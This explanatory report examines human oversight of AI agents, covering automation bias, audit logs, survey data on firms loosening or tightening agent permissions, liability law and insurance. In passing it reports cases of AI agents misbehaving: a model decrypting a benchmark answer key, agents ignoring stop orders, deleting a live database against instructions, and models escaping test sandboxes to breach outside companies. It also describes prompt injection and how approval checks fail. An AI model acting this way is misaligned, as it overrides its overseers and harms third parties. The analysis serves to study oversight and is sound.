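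Automation bias can also leave people doing worse with an automated aid than without one. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid who faced the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

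These findings apply fairly directly to overseeing AI agents, because the reviewer is still a person. A refund clerk who sees an agent's recommendation first may check the order less carefully than a clerk who starts with the order. The half-hour limit on vigilance applies less exactly, because approval prompts arrive often and each requires a click. The clerk's difficulty is therefore noticing the rare bad request among many similar ones.

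### Watched workers and logged software

Being watched can also change how people work. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a large mobile phone factory in China. He placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and they learned that their colleagues had found better ways to do the job but hid them when managers were nearby, because following the official method was easier than explaining the improvement.

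Bernstein then ran a field experiment in which the factory put curtains around four of 32 production lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10–15% over the following months. The factory still counted each line's output, but managers passing by could no longer see how the workers produced it.

Bernstein's finding that workers hide their best methods from managers doesn't easily apply to software that logs every action. An AI agent has no reason to wait until a manager leaves to use its best methods, and the log records its commands whether or not anyone is watching. A firm can also let the agent experiment in a sandbox and still keep a full record.

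An agent might still behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic describes Claude working out which benchmark it was taking and decrypting the answer key. If developers penalize a model in training for what appears in its logs, the model may also learn to leave a cleaner log without behaving better.

Bernstein's findings are more relevant to the staff who use AI. Heavy monitoring could push them towards unapproved tools, as slow reviews seem to have done in the OneTrust survey. Almost a third of respondents to the Vanson Bourne survey reported that such tools were in use. Pogorelec reports that one respondent, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company, admitted to uploading company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the security risk.

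### No record, no reader or no time

Oversight can fail because the firm has no record of what the agent did, because nobody reads the record, or because someone notices a problem too late to stop it. More logging fixes only the first of these failures.

Missing records seem to be common. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. Some coding tools save session logs automatically, though, so more records may exist than the developers realize. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software vendor AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organizations didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. Firms may also overestimate how complete their records are. In a survey by the security company Illumio, 84% claimed visibility into their agents,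 but only 49% could audit every action.

A complete log of an agent's actions may not explain to an investigator why the agent took them. If hidden instructions in a file lead an agent to send data to an attacker, the log may show only a successful, authorized transfer. Anthropic therefore inspects tool outputs before the agent reads them.

Keeping a good record doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut back on reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code their agents produced. Longer logs would make review even harder unless software picked out the few entries that a person needed to read. OpenAI uses an AI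 agent to analyse suspicious activity in this way, but somebody has to check that the agent is picking out the right entries.

Even an attentive reviewer can be too slow. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox, and although she could see what was happening, it didn't stop when she told it to. If an agent deletes five messages a second, it can delete 300 in the minute it takes someone to find another way to shut it down.

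A single command can leave even less time to intervene. In one internal case, Anthropic's automated check stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Someone watching the cluster might have noticed the damage immediately but been unable to prevent it.

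### Limits that work without attention

An approval gate protects a firm only if the reviewer catches bad requests. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy and proposes 100 wrong refunds of $80 in a week. If a clerk catches 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about $6,900 still goes out. The clerk has formal authority over these payments, but in practice the agent decides them. If the payment system limited refunds of that kind to $2,000 a week, the firm could lose no more than that even if the clerk approved everything. The cap would also delay some correct refunds in a busy week.

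Limits on what an agent can reach also hold when nobody is watching, unless a tired user can remove them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also acknowledges that a "fatigued approval click" can let a command run outside Claude Code's sandbox. In the original version of Claude Cowork, no process outside the virtual machine could grant such exceptions. A firm that wants to protect its limits from approval fatigue should let someone other than the person who answers the prompts control them.

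Reversibility also protects a firm when a reviewer misses a mistake, but only if someone notices it later. In the earlier refund audit example, each weekly sample had about a 40% chance of including one of the agent's ten wrong refunds. If the retailer can recover its money for four weeks, the chance that all four samples miss the wrong refunds is about 13%. If the auditor recognizes only half of the wrong refunds sampled, the chance of missing the problem for all four weeks rises to about 36%. Reversibility therefore becomes less useful as reviewers become less attentive, but it gives the firm several chances to notice a mistake, whereas an approval gate gives it one.

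Developers seem to want these protections too. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses.

Some actions are hard to limit or reverse, such as sending a legal notice or making a large payment to a stranger. A person's approval may be the best protection a firm has for these, so it should keep the requests few and readable and measure whether the reviewer catches bad ones. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. A retailer could plant 50 wrong payment requests over several months, with the payment system set to block them if the clerk approves. If the clerk caught 40, the clerk's true catch rate would plausibly be between about 67% and 89%, and the retailer could decide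 whether that was good enough for the sums involved.

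## Whether firms loosened or tightened limits in 2025 and 2026

Most firms seem to have let AI agents do more without approval in 2025 and 2026, while keeping a person in charge of the riskiest actions. These limits are temporary if firms go on to drop approval for one kind of work after another, rather than keeping it where mistakes do serious harm. Most surveys on this come from companies that sell security software or advice, and they are easy to misread because they cover different actions and periods.

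### Signs of loosening

The broadest evidence that firms loosened limits is a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio. Zorz (2026) reported in October, in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that 70% of them let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

A firm needs only one such action to answer yes, so the 70% doesn't measure how much work agents now do alone. The question also leaves out approval requirements that firms added. A retailer that stopped requiring approval for password resets but began requiring it for payments to new bank accounts would be in the 70%, even if it had become stricter overall.

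Only 49% of respondents could audit every action their agents took, so at least a fifth of the firms must have dropped an approval requirement without that ability. This counts against the idea that firms delegate more only once they have better controls.

Respondents also named their two main controls for AI. A defined list of what the agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter, while instructions built into the AI, external containment and human oversight were near the top. A firm may use such a list without naming it as one of its two main controls. Still, the result is odd, because most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

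Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara blamed the difficulty of deciding what a new agent should be allowed to do. Firms "decide to lock things down once they understand the agent better", he told Zorz, but rarely do so. Illumio sells software that restricts access, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. If he is right, many firms start with loose limits that they plan to tighten, which doesn't fit the view that firms start with strict limits and gradually loosen them. In the same survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

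Large companies had been much more cautious in the summer of 2025. The research arm of PYMNTS, a business news site, surveyed 60 chief product officers at American firms with at least $1 billion in revenue for *From Zero to Beta* (2025), and 98% would not give agents the power to act in core systems. Three months later, after another survey of 60 chief product officers, its *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) described agents as having gone from a theory to "an operational department".

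Part of the change since then is that more firms have agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from large organizations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. A company that deployed its first agent in 2026 could truthfully tell Illumio that AI now does things that used to need approval, even if it hadn't relaxed any existing agent's settings.

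### A reversal in August 2026

The best-known evidence of tightening comes from the technology news site VentureBeat, which surveys its readers and panel members. It asked whether their organizations let AI agents change production systems (the live systems a business and its customers use) based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a large shift within a month.

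| Respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards this within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The August wave had 140 self-selected respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organizations with autonomous agents. They were not the same people who answered in July. People with the final say on purchases made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. This change can't explain the fall, because those people were more permissive and a larger share of them should have raised the August figure. The published numbers imply that the figure for other respondents also fell, from roughly 65% to 50%.

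However, part of the new caution may reflect a change in who responded. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies don't usually change their testing tools that fast, so the August respondents probably came from somewhat different firms.

The July figure may also have been unusually high. In June, VentureBeat found that 66% let low-risk agents make changes without review or were building towards that. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June survey had 157 respondents, all at organizations with 100 or more employees. If the June figure leaves out firms without agents, the fall from June to August is ten points, about half the fall from July. If it includes them, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall is 19 points.

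Firms seem to have changed their plans more than their current practice. In June, 34% already allowed unreviewed changes and 33% were working towards them. In August, the figures among firms with agents were 32% and 24%. This may be because dropping a plan is easier than taking a permission away from an agent that people rely on.

Failures gave firms some reason for caution, but they don't always lead firms to tighten their limits. Among the August respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. But VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, which covers the July wave, found that enterprises misled by a bad test result were the most likely to take people out of the loop. One possible reason is that firms with the most agents have both the most failures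 and the most to gain from automation.

Spending plans did not change much either. In August, the share planning to keep human approval had doubled, but 30% expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 31% in July. If a firm keeps requiring approvals as it adds agents but doesn't pay for more reviewers, its reviewers will probably rush, as Anthropic saw in its tests.

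### How both surveys can be right

Illumio and VentureBeat got similar answers about similar actions. Roughly three in ten of Illumio's respondents would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment unchecked. In VentureBeat's August wave, 32% of respondents with agents already allowed unreviewed production changes in specific low-risk cases.

The surveys seem to conflict because Illumio's 70% covers any action over a whole year, while the drop VentureBeat reported covers one risky type of action over a month. The same retailer could be in both Illumio's 70% and VentureBeat's 42%. It would be in the 70% if its clerks approved every refund in October 2025 and its agent paid refunds of up to $100 without approval by October 2026. It would also be in the 42% if it planned in July to let an agent update the live payment software after automated tests, then decided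 in August to keep requiring an engineer's approval.

Managers are under pressure both to approve AI projects faster and to control them better. In the Vanson Bourne survey, Pogorelec reported, 87% said AI initiatives need faster authorization for their company to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also said that approval, monitoring and control need to be more effective, so nearly four in five respondents wanted both. Routine approvals are the obvious ones to cut, since dropping them saves time and leaves reviewers freer to check the rest. A separate report, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), found that most companies want IT systems that run themselves, yet 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

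### The same questions over several quarters

A survey that repeats its questions is better evidence of change than two surveys with different wording. The *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) and its later editions, from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, asked American executives at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more how they manage the risks of AI agents, with the following results.

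| Answer | Share over time |
|---|---|
| Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and will require a human in the loop | 45% (Q2 2025), 61% (Q3 2025) |
| Agents get no access to sensitive data without human oversight | 45% (Q2 2025), 63% (Q3 2025), 60% (Q4 2025) |
| A person validates outputs but does not oversee each action | 25% (Q2 2025), 42% (Q3 2025), 57% (Q1 2026), 52% (Q2 2026) |
| Agents may not decide alone in defined high-risk cases | 43% (Q1 2026), 49% (Q3 2026) |

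These answers suggest tightening, especially in the third quarter of 2025, but companies may have been setting limits on new agents without tightening the limits on old ones. The share deploying agents had risen from 33% to 42%, and companies with agents in use have more reason to take every kind of precaution. Respondents could give several answers, and other precautions became more popular at the same time. The share looking to use agents from trusted technology providers rose from 55% to 74%.

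The answer about validating outputs could reflect either loosening or tightening, depending on what a company did before. Checking only the result is looser than approving every action but stricter than checking nothing. The increase in this answer fits the Claude Code data, in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but still stepped in.

KPMG's figures also vary too much between quarters for small changes to mean anything. The share of executives expecting people mainly to manage and direct agents fell from 76% to 27% in one quarter, then rose to 57% in the next. Reported deployment fell from 42% to 26% at the end of 2025, then rose to 54% in the first quarter of 2026. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), which had 130 respondents, explained the fall partly by leaders adopting stricter definitions of an agent.

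KPMG published two different figures for the same quarter in early 2026. The slides for its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) give 57% for output validation, while its press release, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), gives 63% for required human validation, up from 22% a year earlier. By either figure, the share more than doubled. The later drop from 57% to 52%, which KPMG reported from 204 respondents, is small enough to be chance.

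The share of businesses that ban autonomous decisions in high-risk cases is the figure most relevant to whether limits last. Cybersecurity Dive reported a share of 43% from the early 2026 edition, and KPMG reported 49% by September. Over the last quarter of that period, the share of companies deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, and the share of leaders confident they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73%. The six-point rise in bans could be chance. But if growing trust weakened every kind of limit, bans should have become less common as confidence and use grew, and there is no sign of that so far.

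KPMG advises companies on AI governance, so it benefits if executives think they need more governance. Its surveys also record what executives say about their companies' policies, which may differ from what the companies' agents can do.

Companies may also cut back on agents for reasons unrelated to oversight. In KPMG's global survey for the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of business leaders said they had scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026). Switching off an expensive agent ends its autonomy, but it isn't evidence that managers wanted more control.

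### What companies did after incidents

Incidents are a way to test whether limits last, because they give a company a sudden reason to tighten them. In the model where a firm learns from its clean record, an accident restores the limit, and another run of clean deployments removes it again.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to a customer, the technology investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan work without changing anything.

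Like other limits on what an agent can reach, the separation works even when nobody is paying attention. It stays until somebody decides to remove it, whereas an instruction to check more carefully is more likely to lapse once people forget the accident.

Several incidents then came to light in the summer of 2026. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to an internal test. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems, one of which had gone unnoticed for months. In August, Meta reported that one of its models had breached another company during a security test, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot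 turned out to have left its test environment to look up answers.

These models were in tests at AI developers, so the incidents are weak evidence of the limits that ordinary firms set. They may still have influenced those firms, since most of the disclosures came between late July and early August, about when VentureBeat's respondents became more cautious. Plumb points out that the data do not establish a cause. If alarm about the incidents was the main reason, the share of firms planning to keep human approval should fall again after a period with few such incidents. If the share stays near 42%, the caution probably has a more lasting cause.

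Anthropic tightened its own limits further in October 2026. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The suspension gave Anthropic more control but made its tests a poorer guide to how an agent behaves on the live internet. It came ten weeks after the July disclosures, so the earlier incidents had not led Anthropic to cut off access completely. In early December, the suspension was less than two months old, too recent to show whether such a restriction lasts.

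Anthropic had moved in the other direction with its customers in August, when it replaced manual approval with an automated check as the default for many Claude Code users. Within about two months, it dropped one limit that depended on people's attention and added another that didn't. Answering either "tightened" or "loosened" in a survey about its 2026 limits would therefore be misleading.

### How often agents exceed their limits

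Incidents that make the news are a small and unusual sample. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security products. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reported that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of their enterprises. At 29%, the incident had a measurable impact, while 35.6% had caught a near miss before any material harm.

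Strict limits were uncommon in the EMA survey, which suggests that incidents don't reliably make firms tighten them. Only 32.7% gave agents only the access their tasks needed, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent had authority for an action at the moment it acted, and 46% were already scaling agents across several departments.

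These figures come from a single point in time, so some firms may have had even looser limits before their incidents. "Outside the intended scope" can cover anything from opening the wrong folder to deleting customer records. For small mistakes, a firm may reasonably repair the damage and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

When an agent went out of scope, however, 54.5% of firms needed hours and manual work to contain it, while 32.2% could do so automatically within minutes. Firms in the slower group have more reason to keep requiring approval for actions that do their damage quickly.

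About 30% of pilot projects had been paused indefinitely or ended. Security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of those, so security concerns helped to stop roughly one pilot in seven. But EMA found that many firms did not clean up after these pilots, even though the agents had received logins and access to live systems. A manager may believe the firm has withdrawn from a risky project while the agent's permissions are still in place. Anyone who later restarts the pilot or steals the agent's login then gets its old access without a new decision to grant it.

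In the Vanson Bourne survey, 46% of firms that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. When a firm no longer knows what its agents are allowed to do, its limits can loosen without anyone deciding to trust the agents more.

### Erosion, a cycle or a split

Approvals for routine work appear to have eroded steadily, as Illumio's 70% figure and the Claude Code data both suggest. For riskier work, bans on autonomous decisions held up as more companies deployed agents, and more of VentureBeat's respondents planned to keep approval.

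The evidence for a cycle is incomplete. Companies tightened limits after incidents, but showing a full cycle would require finding a limit that a company added after an accident and dropped after a quiet period. Replit's separation of databases is part of its product, and Anthropic's suspension is too recent to show one. The change in VentureBeat's figures from June to August might be the start of a cycle, or it might only reflect three different groups of readers.

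The evidence best fits limits that vary by type of task. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, a company that sells automation software. Most found agents more trustworthy outside core business areas, and only 6% fully trusted them to run essential processes from start to finish. In VentureBeat's August survey, 27% of the full sample already let some low-risk agents change live systems on their own, while 35% ruled this out for the foreseeable future.

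However, a split can hide a slower loosening of limits, because each company decides for itself what counts as high-risk. A bank that bans autonomous decisions in 20 kinds of case in 2026, but in only five by 2028, would give KPMG the same answer both times. The share of companies with bans could stay at 49% while the bans covered fewer kinds of case.

Researchers could detect this by asking the same companies each year which actions on a fixed list require approval, such as paying a $50 refund, paying a $5,000 refund, changing a live database and filing a document with a regulator. If companies stop requiring approval for the $50 refund but keep requiring it for the other three for several years, the split is real. If they next drop it for the $5,000 refund and then for the database change, they are loosening limits on consequential work too, only more slowly.

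## How law, liability and insurance affect the limits

A retailer may stop requiring approval for $5,000 refunds because its agent has become more reliable, or because it has noticed that customers bear most of the loss when the agent is wrong. In the second case, the retailer will probably keep the limit only if someone outside the firm gives it a reason to. Courts can make the firm pay for the harm, regulators can require the limit, and insurers can charge more without it. At the end of 2026, these pressures mostly lead firms to name someone responsible for an agent, and do much less to ensure that this person can follow and correct what the agent does.

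### How liability changes the calculation

In the earlier model, skipping approval gained the firm 6 per deployment but carried a 2% risk of an accident costing 400. If customers bore 300 of that 400, the firm dropped the approval requirement. If the law entitles those customers to compensation and all of them claim it successfully, the firm's expected loss rises from 2 to 8 and it keeps the requirement. But claiming takes time and evidence, and if fewer than two thirds of the customers succeed, the expected loss stays below 6 and the firm still drops the requirement.

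A firm also can't lose more than it owns. A start-up with assets of 150 would expect to lose at most 3 per deployment, however strict the law is.

Liability gives a firm less reason to keep a limit as its agent improves. At a 1% risk, even a firm that pays for all the harm expects to lose only 4. It drops approval, which is reasonable because it saves more than that by doing so. A legal mandate would keep approval in place at 1% and even at 0.01%. Liability can therefore preserve a limit while the limit is worth its cost to everyone affected, but keeping it longer takes a direct mandate.

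### Rulings on what a firm's system said or did

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline gave no reductions after travel.

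Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

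A regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled similarly in the same month. A business-information website had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator said its software had matched the records with no person involved. The court held the operator responsible because it had chosen to publish this way.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades between computer programs. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2 sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. A firm that relies on undoing its agent's mistakes may likewise have no right to undo a deal with an outsider.

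None of these systems was a modern AI agent, and the Canadian decision binds no other court. Still, a firm that deliberately gives an agent its payment login seems to have a weaker excuse than Air Canada had.

The rulings make firms pay for errors, whether or not anyone was overseeing the system. Air Canada would probably have owed the same C$812 if a clerk had approved the chatbot's reply without reading it. A firm can respond by making its agent more accurate without getting better at following what the agent does.

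Contracts with AI suppliers leave much of the loss with the firm that deploys the agent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other model suppliers offer comparable terms. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $500,000 to its agent's wrong payments could recover at most $60,000 from the supplier. The main exception is that several suppliers cover their customers against intellectual property claims. These terms give deployers more reason to limit their agents but suppliers less reason to make the agents safe.

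People harmed by an agent may also struggle to prove their case. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume in some cases that a firm's fault had caused the harm. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. But they are aimed at manufacturers and cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refused.

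### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight duties, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, days before they were due to start. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would generally be in the first group. A retailer's refund agent would probably be in neither, so the duties wouldn't apply to it.

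Private firms can also keep using a high-risk system they had in service before the relevant date without meeting these duties, unless its design changes significantly. This gives them a reason to deploy early and avoid significant design changes afterward. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying model would count as one.

Article 14 sets design requirements for providers, the companies that develop these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which has the current legal text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people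 must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The July amendments softened the EU AI Act's general duty to train staff in AI but kept the requirement for competent overseers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

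*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) identifies a gap between the two articles. Providers must design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but under the paper's interpretation deployers don't have to put those measures into practice. A court might disagree, because Article 26 tells deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It also lets them organize their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's oversight measures, which seems to assume that they will implement them.

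Article 26 demands more than a named reviewer, but even on the stricter reading it doesn't require anyone to measure whether the overseer catches mistakes. A trained recruiter with the power to overrule a screening agent might satisfy it while approving each of the agent's rejections after two seconds.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents, because the article assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

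The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, goes further for a narrower set of decisions. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because nobody had spoken to the drivers and Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge. The staff review therefore did not exempt Uber from the rule. The rule covers only serious decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to an agent that changes a company's live database.

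### Named executives in finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks and many other financial firms to make a named executive responsible for each main area of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the executive, provided they can show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Regulators have already applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied too heavily on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's assurances about an agent could be in a similar position.

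Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which covers banks, insurers and pension funds, works in much the same way. The prudential regulator, APRA, administers it with the securities regulator. Firms must register their accountable executives and defer at least 40% of any substantial bonus for at least four years. An executive who fails to take reasonable steps can lose some of the deferred bonus, and the regulators can disqualify the executive from such roles.

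Both regimes ensure that somebody is answerable, but neither requires that person to understand what a particular agent is doing. An executive responsible for 200 agents can't watch them, so reasonable steps will mostly mean setting up controls and keeping evidence of them. That could favour approval gates over better protections, because a log of approvals is easy to show to a regulator even if nobody read the requests. A retail bank told Bosch and colleagues that it requires a person in the loop for every AI system, and this may be part of the reason.

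### Official guidance and voluntary commitments

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter than any of these laws. The Australian Signals Directorate published it in May with the American agencies CISA and the NSA and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting critical records. The organization, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

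The guidance is also unusually direct in recommending that firms give up performance for control. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, it advises firms to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It also recommends widening an agent's access and autonomy in stages. The agencies therefore treat at least some of today's limits as temporary.

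One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios shows how a firm can have records and still lack oversight. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The logs look legitimate, which delays detection. To make records more trustworthy, the agencies recommend that agents be unable to alter the logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

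The six agencies' advice describes real oversight better than the laws do, but nobody has to follow it. EY found that 41% of organizations already let agents make or approve material business decisions, which is hard to reconcile with using them only for low-risk tasks. After an accident, a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care might still compare the firm's conduct with the advice.

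In the United States, the nearest deadlines apply to six technology companies, not to ordinary deployers such as a retailer or hospital that uses their models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

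The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could shift to developers some of the losses that supplier contracts now leave with deployers. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

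Insurance can strengthen or weaken limits, depending on whether the insurer can tell if a firm uses them. In the example with a 2% risk, an insurer that can tell would charge a firm about 8 more per deployment without approval gates. Dropping the gates saves the firm only 6, so it keeps them. An insurer that can't tell has to charge the same either way, so the firm gains 6 by dropping them.

Most insurers seem to cover AI agents' mistakes without having decided to. CSIS cites a July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells cover for AI agents, that put over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in "silent" cover. These are older policies that would pay for an agent's mistakes because nobody thought to exclude them. They weaken limits because they cover the firm without any conditions on its use of agents.

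Insurers are preparing to close this gap. Since January 2026, three standard clauses have let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and CSIS reports that Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard clauses, is drafting others for AI agents. Insurance Journal (2026) found that nobody yet knew how many insurers would use the existing clauses, and a lawyer it interviewed expected some not to use them because strict exclusions make a policy harder to sell.

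An insurance exclusion for AI leaves the firm to bear the loss, which gives it more reason to limit its agents or not use them at all. But it doesn't reward good oversight. The broadest exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, also rules out claims about a firm's own AI policies and procedures, so careful and careless firms both lose cover.

A few insurers offer cover on conditions.

| Insurer | Position on AI losses | What it asks of the firm |
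|---|---|---|
| W.R. Berkley | Wrote an exclusion for executives' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies | Nothing, since no control restores the cover |
| AIG | Filed for an exclusion but has no current plans to use it | No AI conditions announced with the filing |
| Beazley | Offers cover subject to its AI questions | Answers about how the firm governs AI |
| Munich Re | Pays if a system misses an agreed level of accuracy | An agreed performance target |
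| Armilla | Covers up to $25 million | Independent certification of the system |
| AIUC | Covers up to $50 million | Audits against its own standard, AIUC-1 |

The details come mainly from CSIS, though Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's standard and Armilla AI itself describes the certification. Public accounts of these policies don't mention a rule that a person must approve particular actions, though individual contracts may contain one. Armilla's head of AI policy, Phil Dawson, told TPI Media Group that firms use advanced AI largely so that people no longer have to help with decisions or oversee them. Insurers of this kind seem to prefer evidence that an agent works reliably to having a person watch it.

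The larger insurers may require only documentation, which a firm can provide without changing any permissions. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises firms to document who governs and owns their AI before they renew a policy. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarizes, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and they enforced them inconsistently.

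CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. That seems premature while many of the exclusions remain unused and the policies with conditions are small. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry first builds standards, ways to monitor agents and shared data on incidents. Monitoring would matter most for oversight, because it would let insurers base premiums on the limits a firm actually places on its agents.

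### Should the law require a person's approval?

Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight can be costly and can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work by itself. Anthropic has advised regulators against requiring approval of every action. It has a financial interest in that advice, since it earns more when agents run freely, but the advice is also supported by the tests in which reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

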